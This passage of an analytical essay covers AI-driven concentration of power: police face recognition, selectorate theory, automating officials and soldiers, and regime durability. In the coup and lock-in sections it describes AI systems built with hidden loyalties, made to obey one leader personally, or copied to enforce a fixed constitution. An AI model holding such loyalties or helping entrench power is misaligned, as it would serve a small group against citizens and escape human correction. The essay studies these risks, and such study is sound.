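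Results elsewhere have been less impressive. *England*, an article by Statewatch, another campaign group, quotes figures of 117 arrests from 2.2 million face scans in Essex, or about one arrest per 19,000 scans.

London's system leaves a future government less data than the American databases do, because it keeps no biometric record of people who don't match the watchlist. But a later government could change that rule without buying new cameras. Police also routinely film demonstrations, as Statewatch points out, and can run face recognition on the footage afterwards.

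The system is still spreading. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, is paying for 40 more camera vans, which would bring the total to 50. British Transport Police's *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations* announces that the force is extending its own trial to Underground stations. In June, SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reported that the Met planned to put lamppost cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year. The London Assembly's *Mayor forced to reveal handheld live facial recognition trial* (2026) says the public learned of a trial of handheld devices only after an Assembly member kept asking about it. By November, 100 officers were using the devices on the streets, according to Big Brother Watch (2026), which objected to the trial.

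Parliament may soon replace the Met's policy with a statute. On 4 November the government promised new laws and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The next day, IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026) reported that the Home Office was considering live face recognition for immigration enforcement at transport hubs and public events. The Met's 2024 policy already lets officers build hotspot watchlists for crimes that include immigration offences.

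## How can power concentrate when every system does its job?

Power concentrates when the people who hold it need the consent of fewer others. Automation can cause this without any malfunction, because a machine that does a job properly also replaces a worker who could have refused to do it. How much this matters depends on how much such refusals restrained rulers in the past.

### When people refuse

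In March 1920, a paramilitary brigade occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, as chancellor. The elected government fled. But many civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank would not give him money, and a general strike stopped the trams and cut off the power. Kapp gave up after four days.

Human discretion restrains a ruler only if enough people use it. In Iran in January 2026, the security forces fired on protesters, and the regime survived. Refusal can also work against an elected government. The brigade got into Berlin partly because most army commanders would not fire on it.

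Workers and taxpayers have a slower kind of leverage. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) draws on the historian Charles Tilly's argument that states became more responsive because they needed their citizens' labour, taxes and military service. A government that wants productive workers and willing soldiers has a reason to give them schools and rights. Autocracies depend on people too, at least to staff their security forces.

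### Who has to be kept loyal

Selectorate theory models this dependence. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate, S, is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, W, is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. In a democracy, S is the electorate and W is roughly half of it, while in a military dictatorship W may be a few dozen officers.

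A leader can spend money on public goods, which benefit everyone, or on private rewards for the coalition. If the leader has a budget of R and spends P on public goods, each of the coalition's W members can receive at most (R − P)/W in private rewards. The smaller W is, the more each member gains when the leader cuts public goods.

Suppose the leader of a country of 10 million people has $100 million to spend. Clinics would cost the whole sum and be worth $200 to each resident, or $2 billion in total. If the leader needs 1,000 supporters, each could get $100,000 in cash instead, and would prefer it. If the leader needs 4 million, the cash comes to $25 each, and they would prefer the clinics. Cash and clinics are worth the same to each supporter when the leader needs 500,000.

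A coalition of a given size is more loyal when the selectorate is larger. Supporters who help a rival take power can't be sure that the rival will keep them on. If the rival needs 1,000 people and can choose them from a selectorate of a million, each defector has a one in 1,000 chance of a place, compared with one in two if the selectorate is 2,000. Supporters who are easy to replace will stay loyal for less money, so the leader can keep more of the budget.

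The evidence for the theory is disputed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that governments with larger coalitions provided more public goods. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone objected in 2008 that the statistical method did not properly separate coalition size from democracy in general. When they corrected the method, many of the results weakened or disappeared. The theory is therefore a better guide to a leader's incentives than to how much the public would lose from a given fall in coalition size.

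Automation lowers W when it lets a leader do without people whose support mattered only because of their work. In a democracy it doesn't lower W directly, because a leader still needs the support of half the voters even if none of them has a job. But officials, judges and soldiers have to enforce an election result. If a losing president can govern without them, the size of the coalition the law requires matters much less.

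### Watching subordinates or replacing them

| Group | What it can withhold | How automation weakens it | What leverage remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers and police | Force | Machines do more of the watching and some of the fighting | People still make most arrests and maintain the machines |
| Officials | Cooperation and information | Software monitors them or decides cases itself | Someone has to set the rules and deal with failures |
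| Workers | Labour | Strikes cost less if AI can do the work | Jobs that machines do badly |
| Taxpayers | Revenue | More tax comes from the profits of a few companies | Those companies gain leverage |

Dictators have a particular reason to want automation. A talented general can win wars but also lead a coup, so dictators often choose loyal but mediocre subordinates and govern badly as a result. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, a summary of an article written with Bruce Schneier, Gunitsky (2026) argues that AI offers rulers a way out of this trade-off, by letting them monitor subordinates more closely or replace them.

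In China, a monitoring system called Zero Trust compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored. Replacing officials with AI is still mostly a plan. Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could do the work of half the country's officials, and in 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years.

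Gunitsky doubts that this would free a ruler from depending on people. Someone has to build, maintain and retrain the systems, and the ruler can't judge that work. An engineer could delay an alert about a coup by a few hours, or make a camera network fail when it would help the plotters. When technology workers began to leave Russia in 2022, the government exempted them from conscription and subsidised their mortgages. These are private rewards of the kind selectorate theory predicts, and they brought some engineers into the ruling coalition without benefiting the public.

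The argument assumes that AI systems will keep needing engineers. Gunitsky mentions a prominent researcher who expects the systems to become fully autonomous soon, and then the engineers would lose their leverage too. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, identifies a different limit on regimes: they still rely on people to use force, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey. Xinjiang's large police workforce is evidence that this limit applies to present-day surveillance, though armed machines could eventually change that.

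### Civil servants whom nobody can fully observe

In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Nagawa (2026) calls civil servants a neglected source of democratic resilience. They can delay an abusive order, leak it or refuse to carry it out because politicians can't perfectly observe what they think or do.

For example, an official who is told to remove eligible voters from the register might process the files very slowly. A minister would find it hard to tell this from an ordinary backlog. Software might make the difference obvious by comparing the official's speed with that of colleagues, then checking it against emails and building access records. Nagawa argues that states are collecting more data on their own staff and that AI can merge records that were once kept in separate systems. An illiberal leader can then find and punish supposedly disloyal officials in large numbers.

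Nagawa proposes updating the law that protects officials' autonomy to cover data. Many countries already forbid ministers to dismiss civil servants for their politics. A law that addressed data fusion might also stop a ministry from joining personnel files to records of donations or social media posts, which would make the list harder to draw up.

But the same autonomy also protects officials who steal, or who obstruct a lawful policy because they dislike it. The Chinese officials who resisted Zero Trust were not defending democracy. A law could partly address this by allowing audits of public money while restricting searches for political loyalty, though a leader could still use a corruption investigation to remove critics.

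Replacing officials with software would remove the problem of monitoring them, but it would also remove people who can explain their decisions. *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration*, a preprint on automated decisions about benefits and sanctions, argues that democratic government depends on officials who use judgement and give reasons for it. Software that works from statistical patterns can mishandle unusual cases and make it unclear who is responsible for a decision.

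### Coups with fewer accomplices

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that advanced AI could let a very small group take over a state, because the group would no longer need many people to cooperate. A head of state might insist that military AI systems obey the leader personally rather than the law. Someone who helps build such systems might give them a hidden loyalty. The heads of a company or government agency might keep the most capable AI to themselves, giving them better planning and stronger cyber capabilities than anyone who could stop them.

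Wolfgang Kapp's 1920 coup in Germany failed because clerks, bankers and tram drivers would not work for him. If machines had done those jobs and obeyed whoever occupied the chancellery, his coup might have lasted. Such machines reduce the number of accomplices a coup needs. This part of the risk is structural because it would remain even if the police arrested one plotter.

No government has automated its army and ministries to this degree, so no case tests the argument directly. The argument also depends on how unevenly AI is distributed. A legislature, a court and several military commands that each controlled their own systems could resist a president who controlled only one. The argument is therefore most convincing where a single office can command all the important systems, or where one group is far ahead of everyone else in AI.

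### When nobody seizes power

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process that needs no plot. They argue that governments, markets and cultures serve human interests fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human work. As AI takes over that work, people lose influence even if every system does what its operators ask.

Competition pushes companies and governments to rely on AI. A company that waits for human managers to approve each decision loses business to one that lets AI decide in seconds. A government that relies on human analysts worries about falling behind its rivals. Companies and students also stop investing in skills that they expect machines to take over, which makes those skills scarcer and the machines more attractive.

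People could remain well off but have little say in what the economy produces or how the state governs, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income would prevent poverty, but it would leave citizens dependent on a state that no longer needed them.

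*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. This assumption seriously weakens Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which the systems that sustain AI development are breaking down. It does less damage to Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, in which the economy could keep growing throughout.

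Kulveit and colleagues' economic argument depends more on whether AI differs from earlier machines. Labour has received about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, despite the automation of weaving, washing and arithmetic, because people moved into other work. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take the new jobs as well. Past stability can't rule that out, but a lasting fall in labour's share would be an early sign that they were right.

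### What oil states suggest

Some governments already need little tax from their citizens because they live on rents such as oil revenue. Political scientists call them rentier states. Such a government doesn't have to bargain with taxpayers, and it can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Kulveit and colleagues use rentier states to illustrate how AI profits might affect governments.

Evidence is mixed on whether oil harms democracy, an effect often called the resource curse. In 2001, Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those more dependent on oil were less democratic, after adjusting for income and other differences. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods and reported in 2011 that oil had not generally made them more authoritarian. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that the damage began only after the 1970s, when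 many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies and started collecting far more of the revenue.

This dispute suggests that the effect of AI profits would depend on who received them and which institutions were already in place. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and has remained one. AI profits would go to private companies first and, unlike an oil field, some of a company's business can be moved abroad.

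In another respect, the comparison may understate the danger. Oil pays for soldiers and officials but can't do their work, so even a rich oil state has to keep them loyal. AI could supply the money and replace some of these workers. The Gulf monarchies come closest to this today, because foreigners do most of the work in several of them. Many citizens of Qatar and the UAE have generous benefits and secure public jobs but very little say over who governs them.

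### Did democracy depend on workers?

The labour argument is weaker if workers' bargaining power never contributed much to democracy. Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman found conflict over the distribution of wealth in only slightly more than half of the transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2000. Other transitions came from splits within the elite or pressure from abroad.

Schooling is also ambiguous evidence. Kulveit and colleagues present mass education as a response to the state's dependence on its citizens. Agustina Paglayan, whose work they cite, argues that governments expanded schools after mass violence in order to teach obedience. Kulveit and colleagues also cite South Korea and Taiwan as autocracies that educated their people and became democracies about two generations later. Singapore has educated its people at least as well, but the same party has governed it since 1959.

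A 2019 study by Sirianne Dahlum, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Tore Wig, covering more than a century of opposition movements, supports the argument better. Movements dominated by industrial workers or the urban middle classes were more likely than others to bring about democracy, and the pattern was clearest for industrial workers. Factory workers could strike, but they were also concentrated in cities and had unions, so the finding doesn't show how much the value of their labour mattered. Job losses would probably weaken one source of democratic pressure and leave others, such as elite rivalry and the vote.

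### Companies that grow without a coup

Companies can gain power that governments lose. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) start from the idea that a free society exists in a "narrow corridor", where the state is strong enough to govern and citizens are strong enough to restrain it. They argue that very capable AI could push a country out of this corridor, towards either a despotic state or a weak one overshadowed by private organisations with better AI.

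AI companies grow large partly because training a leading model is a big fixed cost. If training costs $10 billion, for example, a company with 100 million customers has to recover $100 from each, while a rival with 10 million has to recover $1,000. The larger company can charge less or spend more on its next model. The advantage has limits because every answer also uses computing power, so serving more customers means paying for more chips.

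That need makes AI companies dependent on a few suppliers. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes how these supply relationships overlap with lending and share ownership. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers to finance some of the payments and bought about $1 billion of its shares on 20 November. Google, which sells competing models, bought about $10 billion of shares and has agreed to provide up to $10 billion more in financing, subject to conditions. Anthropic also has some leverage over its suppliers, since a supplier that expects years of payments needs its customer to survive.

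Control inside a company can be narrower still. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) divides its shares into five classes:

| Class | Holder | Power |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One vote per share, together 49.9 per cent of general votes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent of general votes |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
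| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few specified matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | No vote, except where the law requires one |

If most of Anthropic's founders agree, they decide every general vote, however many shares the company later sells. Public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome", according to the filing. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if the founders are deadlocked, their votes follow the public vote. The founders' special voting power ends once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, but they would keep this control after doing so.

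The trust is meant to be a separate check. Its five seats are for trustees with no financial interest in the company, who have real influence because they choose most of the directors. But the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). According to Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the founders and employees together can also overrule it.

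The case for this structure is that investors who want quick profits can't force the company to neglect safety. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' returns against the interests of the people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The case against it is that the protection depends on a few people's judgement, and ordinary shareholders can do little if that judgement is poor.

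Such arrangements are common. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares, according to figures Lichtenberg cites. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have outperformed comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. That is somewhat reassuring for investors, but share returns don't measure whether the companies' power is good for anyone else.

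### Would competition keep power spread out?

Several companies develop leading models, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only a few months behind. This is good evidence that no company has a lasting monopoly. It also makes it less likely that one group will use AI that nobody else can match, although a lead of a few months might be enough for a coup. But competition does little to protect soldiers, officials or workers from being replaced. If ten companies sell software that does the work of tax inspectors, a government can replace its inspectors more cheaply than if only one company sells it.

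Falling training costs help people outside the leading companies too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a given standard falls about threefold each year. At that rate, matching today's performance three years from now would take one twenty-seventh of the computation. But if the computation used for the most advanced models kept growing at the paper's estimate of 4.5 times a year, it would rise about ninetyfold over the same period. New capabilities would therefore stay expensive even as older ones spread widely.

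Cheap AI can still shift power towards citizens. Page (2026) suggests in *AI and democracy* that people could use it to check politicians' claims and compare them with past statements, work that now takes time and expertise. This would help most where voters can remove a politician who misleads them. It would not replace the bargaining power that workers lose when their employers no longer need them.

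Governments also have considerable power over AI companies. Gunitsky recounts how, in June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company switched them off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. This is strong evidence that AI companies are not already beyond the state's control, but much weaker evidence that power will stay dispersed, because an executive branch that can cut off a leading model with one order has gained a form of control over everyone who relies on it.

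## Could concentrated power become impossible to correct?

No known regime has been beyond correction. Permanence is hard to achieve because a regime can end in several ways and would have to prevent nearly all of them. Some writers argue that advanced AI could make this possible. Their case depends on technologies that don't exist yet and, in most versions, on the regime having no strong foreign rivals.

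### How autocracies end

Coups have removed far more dictators than popular uprisings have. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008.

| What removed the leader | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coup | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
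| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

The count leaves out leaders who died naturally, retired on schedule or lost an election. It also covers only leaders, and regimes often outlive them. When assassins killed Egypt's president Anwar Sadat in 1981, Hosni Mubarak, a member of the same ruling group, took over and little else changed. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) therefore defines a regime by the written or unwritten rules that decide which group leaders come from and who can influence them.

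One study identified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, with a median life of 14 years. Only about 45 per cent of leadership changes brought down the regime, and more than half of the regimes that fell were replaced by another autocracy. The risk of a regime falling in a given year ranged from about 2 per cent for monarchies to 13 per cent for military regimes.

Coups, uprisings, insurgencies and invasions ended more than 80 per cent of regimes built around one person and more than 60 per cent of those run by a dominant party. Military regimes more often ended through elections or rule changes. Leaders who govern alone have good reason to hold on to power, since 69 per cent of them faced exile, prison or death after losing office. Fewer than one in five endings by force led to democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of the others. Geddes and colleagues did not adjust these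 figures for other differences between countries.

Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, used a broader definition and counted more than 1,900 regimes, including democracies, since 1789. Coups were again the most common ending, followed by changes that the people in power directed. Regimes were also more likely to break down in poor countries and when growth was weak. Economic failure seldom ends a regime directly, but it makes coups and uprisings more likely.

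Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, describe a shift in the threats to autocracies since the end of the Cold War, from coups towards popular revolt. One reason is that military regimes, which made up 38 per cent of autocracies between 1940 and 1990, have since fallen below 10 per cent.

*When Dictators Die* (2016) reported that 79 dictators had died in office since 1946, and that the regime survived in 92 per cent of cases. But a successor can reverse a dictator's decisions without ending the regime. After Stalin died, Nikita Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers while the Communist Party stayed in power. Figures on how long regimes last therefore understate how often somebody corrects a regime's decisions.

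### The arithmetic of permanence

A regime's hazard rate is the chance that it ends in a given year, given that it has lasted until then. If several causes each have their own rate and don't affect one another, the total rate *h* is their sum:

*h* = *h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₙ

If *h* is the same every year, a regime's chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−*ht*). Half of such regimes end within ln 2 divided by *h* years, or roughly 0.69/*h*, which is their median life. The rates in this table are illustrative.

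| Cause | Chance per year |
|---|---|
| Coup or split in the elite | 2% |
| Mass revolt | 1% |
| Lost election or negotiated exit | 1% |
| Failed succession | 0.5% |
| Defeat in war | 0.5% |
| **Total** | **5%** |

If a regime's risk of falling is 5 per cent a year, its median life is 14 years, which happens to match the data from Geddes and colleagues. Eliminating coups, revolts and elections would remove four-fifths of that risk and raise the median to 69 years, but the chance of lasting 1,000 years would still be only about one in 22,000.

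Eliminating succession crises as well would raise the median to 139 years. An even chance of lasting 1,000 years would require a total annual hazard of about 0.07 per cent, so the regime would also have to cut its risk of defeat in war to about a seventh. Even extremely effective suppression of dissent can't make a regime permanent if it remains moderately vulnerable to other threats.

This model shows how hard permanence is to achieve, but real hazards are neither constant nor independent. Regimes also differ from one another. Suppose half of a group of regimes face an annual hazard of 2 per cent and the other half 13 per cent. After 20 years, nine in ten of the survivors come from the safer half, and the average hazard has fallen from 7.5 to about 3 per cent, even though no regime has become safer. An average for all autocracies is therefore a poor guide to the most durable ones.

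Breakdowns also come in waves. According to Djuve and colleagues, 1 to 5 per cent of regimes broke down each year between 1880 and the First World War, but about 20 per cent did in 1848, when revolution spread across Europe. One such year per century would add about 0.2 percentage points to a regime's average annual risk of breakdown, about three times the total risk that would give it an even chance of lasting a thousand years.

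The ways a ruler can lose power also affect one another. A ruler who purges talented generals is safer from a coup but more likely to lose a war, and an economic crisis can make several threats more likely at once. A single technology might reduce several threats together, in which case counting them would make them seem harder to prevent than they are.

North Korea shows why it is hard to infer that a regime is permanent from how long it has lasted. The Kim family has ruled since 1948, through a famine and two successions from father to son. A regime with a constant 5 per cent chance of losing power each year would have about a 2 per cent chance of lasting that long. But among 280 such regimes, five or six would last that long by chance.

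### The case that technology could change this

The economist Bryan Caplan made an early version of the case in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). The main totalitarian regimes, which tried to control almost every part of life, were short-lived, and Caplan asked whether that was inherent or accidental. Only military defeat removed the Nazis, while Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and communist rule was very secure even while it starved millions. Reform came later, in better conditions, because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth.

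Caplan thinks these leaders lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can prevent this by cutting itself off, but it then stops learning from others, falls behind, and eventually becomes easy to defeat. A totalitarian world government would avoid both problems, because its officials would have nothing to compare it with and it could stagnate without any rival overtaking it.

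The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), treats an "unrecoverable dystopia" as an existential catastrophe alongside extinction. He distinguishes dystopias that only a ruling group wants from those that most inhabitants want and those that nobody wants. The last kind could arise without a tyrant if competition pushed everyone into a situation they would all prefer to leave.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that institutions built on AGI could pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years or longer. The philosopher William MacAskill summarises the method in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A dominant power would write a constitution, train an AGI to enforce it, and give that AGI authority over military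 and police machines. It would store copies of the AGI in many places so that no single attack could destroy them all, and periodically restart the original to check that later versions still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could ask the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they had meant.

Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in as an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely. This definition covers more than power that cannot be corrected. Entrenching a good constitution could count, and so would a ruler who had the power to change course but never wanted to. MacAskill regards such rulers as a central case.

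### What each technology would have to do

To eliminate the risk of a coup, a ruler would need armed machines that could do the soldiers' work and that plotters could not command. Other machines would have to build and repair them, or the ruler would still depend on engineers.

To solve the problem of succession, a ruler would have to stop ageing or leave behind a copy that governed in the same way. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who trained an AGI to imitate him closely, then filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. Nobody can yet stop ageing or copy a mind. An AI that imitated a ruler's style would be easier to build, but the ruler would have to trust it to decide as they would have in situations they never faced.

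Caplan doubts that better surveillance would prolong totalitarian rule, because jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep a country afraid, and the main threat came from secret sceptics inside the party. He thinks a regime would need brain scans that revealed those sceptics, drugs that made people docile, or genetic tests for independent thinking. The genetic proposal is weak at present, because a trait can be partly heritable even if no test can predict it in an individual. Caplan may also underestimate surveillance. Software that compared an official's private messages over 20 years might detect a gradual change of mind, though careful sceptics would write nothing down.

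To make revolt impossible, a regime would need surveillance that finds organisers before they can act, and machines to replace the police and soldiers who might refuse to fire. It can cancel elections without any technology. MacAskill also describes a possibility in which rulers design most new minds, artificial or biological, to support the regime. Such a regime would hardly need to watch anyone, but it would first have to survive a generation that still included people nobody had designed.

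To survive foreign rivals, the regime would have to dominate the world or be impossible to conquer. MacAskill calls the second condition "defense-dominance", meaning that territory is much easier to defend than to take. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until attackers found ways around them. Nuclear weapons have kept their advantage for longer, but the Soviet Union had thousands of them when it collapsed. Even a regime safe from conquest would still face Caplan's problem of comparison, because its officials would know that people abroad lived better.

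**Economic failure and other shocks.** AI would have to keep the economy productive and foresee droughts, epidemics and disruptive inventions. AI that could do original research would also weaken Caplan's dilemma, because a closed country would no longer need ideas from abroad. MacAskill adds that inventions would become less disruptive as a civilisation ran out of important things to discover.

A regime wouldn't need all of this at once. MacAskill proposes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which rulers who are secure for 10 years use that time to become secure for another 20, then another 40. In the hazard model, suppose, again for illustration, that the rulers have a 90 per cent chance of surviving each stage. Their hazard in the first stage is about 1 per cent a year, which would give the regime a median life of 66 years if it stayed constant. But because each stage is twice as long as the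 last, the yearly hazard halves with each stage, and the regime has an even chance of lasting 1,000 years.

The example assumes that each stage leads to the next, but some real rulers have gained time without using it to reduce the danger they faced. Leonid Brezhnev's 18 years in office gave the Soviet leadership stability, but by the end the Politburo was ageing and the economy was slowing.

### Rivals, mistakes and failed predictions

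The survival of independent rivals would undermine most of these scenarios. Rivals can defeat a regime, shelter its exiles and show its officials that another way of life is possible. MacAskill nevertheless thinks a dominant power is reasonably likely after AGI, because AI that speeds up its own development could turn a small lead into a decisive one. How sharply progress would accelerate is one of the main points in dispute. If the acceleration is sharp, a rival a few months behind might never catch up, but if progress is more gradual, rivals will usually have time. Two powers could also agree to let AI enforce a permanent treaty between them, but each would need to verify that the other's machines would uphold the treaty.

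Rulers also lose power through their own mistakes. Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by mistake*, examined every democratisation since 1800 and concluded that more than two-thirds happened because rulers blundered while trying to prevent it. In Chile, Augusto Pinochet held a plebiscite in 1988 to extend his rule and lost. Better advice could have prevented some of these errors, but rulers can ignore good advice. An AGI able to overrule the ruler would itself hold much of the power.

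Part of the problem is that frightened subordinates hide bad news. Stalin disregarded overwhelming evidence that Germany was about to invade in 1941, and Caplan notes that in a totalitarian regime even a warning can sound like disloyalty. An AI system has no career or family to protect, so it might report more honestly, but only if its builders, who have both, trained it to tell the ruler unwelcome things and officials didn't falsify its data. Caplan also warns against exaggerating this weakness, since Stalin's government built nuclear weapons very quickly once it made them a priority.

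Goals could also drift, because a constitution can't anticipate every situation and somebody or something must interpret it. Keeping the original AGI as a reference would protect against gradual change, but it would also preserve any mistake in the original. Current methods for giving AI systems the intended goals are imperfect, so a ruler who relied on them might give control of the army to an AI system with different goals. That would be bad for the ruler but wouldn't necessarily return power to anyone else.

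Predictions that a regime would last have often been wrong. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. In 1979 the American political scientist Jeane Kirkpatrick argued that history gave no grounds for expecting radical totalitarian regimes to transform themselves, and ten years later communist governments were falling across Eastern Europe. In January 1989 the East German leader Erich Honecker said the Berlin Wall would still stand in 50 or 100 years if the reasons for it remained, but it opened that November.

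These failures are a good reason to distrust confident predictions, especially from rulers who benefit from seeming permanent. They are weaker evidence about AGI, because the earlier regimes all relied on mortal leaders and human soldiers. MacAskill compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably for a long time and then settles in one slot. The comparison shows that past change doesn't guarantee future change, but it gives no reason to believe that societies have a stable state to settle into.

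### How likely is it?

Published estimates are few, and they measure different things.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan | A world totalitarian government emerges within 1,000 years and lasts at least 1,000 more | 5% | Personal judgement |
| 80,000 Hours | Stable totalitarianism occurs | Below 1% | A simplified calculation |
| MacAskill | Fall this century in the variance of the future's expected value | About a third | Personal judgement |

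*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes its figure as very uncertain and the result of a "highly simplified calculation". The figure differs from Caplan's 5 per cent, but the two estimates may cover different periods and different kinds of regime.

MacAskill's figure is a fall of a third in variance, which measures how widely the possible futures differ in value. Such a fall would mean that events this century settle much of what is now open, whether well or badly, so the figure is not a probability of tyranny. It also includes human extinction and AI taking power from humanity, although MacAskill attributes most of the fall to other causes. The figure depends on when AGI arrives, and MacAskill cites a forecasting site that gave a 77 per cent chance of its arrival by 2045.

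Other writers have been more reluctant to give numbers. Ord estimates the risk from several kinds of catastrophe but gives no separate figure for dystopia. Sienicki and Sienicki, who treat permanent disempowerment as one of three possible endpoints, give no probability of extinction. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* he named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of that argument and called his own main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

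All these estimates rest on weak evidence. There has never been a world government or an AGI-enforced constitution, so nobody can count how often either lasts. Data on past regimes can't replace that evidence, because those regimes had rivals abroad and depended on people who could refuse to serve them. Caplan acknowledges the guesswork but argues that giving a number makes disagreements clearer and forces people to say how new evidence would change their minds.

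Caplan's conditional estimates are more informative for this reason. If genetic screening for personality became cheap and accurate, he put the probability of the world facing a thousand years of totalitarian rule at 3 per cent if parents controlled the screening and 10 per cent if governments regulated it extensively. The number of countries matters much more. His estimate is 0.1 per cent if that number doesn't fall over the next 1,000 years and 25 per cent if it falls to one. Together with his overall estimate of 5 per cent, this implies that he saw at most about a one in five chance of the world coming under a single government.

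## Why do these harms leave no incident to report?

Most databases and laws that track harm from AI record discrete incidents, but surveillance can make a society less free without causing one. Researchers can still look for the harm in whole populations, much as they do with air pollution.

### One city under five definitions

Suppose a city had 60 protests in the year before its police began using face recognition and 40 in the year after. The system was accurate, the police obeyed the law, and they arrested nobody by mistake. Two public databases and three laws would treat this drop in protests as follows.

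| Scheme | What it covers | What it would record |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | A specific event or traceable episode in which AI helped cause harm or near harm | An "issue", if someone published a study |
| OECD monitor | An event, circumstance or series of events in which AI leads to harm, including harm to communities | Perhaps an incident, if the news covered it |
| EU AI Act | An incident or malfunction that causes death, serious damage or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Probably nothing |
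| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control at leading AI developers | Nothing |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much the same as SB 53 | Nothing |

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reported harms, mostly from the press. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors to check that they can say what happened, to whom and in what setting. Interference with civil liberties counts as harm, but a study that reports a pattern without identifying particular cases belongs among the "issues", a category for harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". The missing protests would fit badly there, because by the time a study reported them, the harm would have both occurred and been detected. According to an older page from the database, news of a Chinese AI "prosecutor" was also not an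 incident, because the "inevitable harm event has not happened yet".

If one organiser told a newspaper that she had called off a march because of the cameras, editors would have an event to record, but the other 19 protests would still go unrecorded. Editors also have some discretion over what counts as an incident. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, describe an entry about YouTube, which allegedly recommended election-fraud videos most often to people who already doubted the result. They accept such harms to society as incidents but find them the hardest to analyse and compare.

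The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, has the broadest definition of an AI incident because it covers the use of AI as well as malfunctions. However, its monitor takes its entries from the news. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, software groups articles about the same event, language models classify each group, and the system adds further articles for up to four days. A year-long decline is not an event in this sense, though the publication of a study about it might be.

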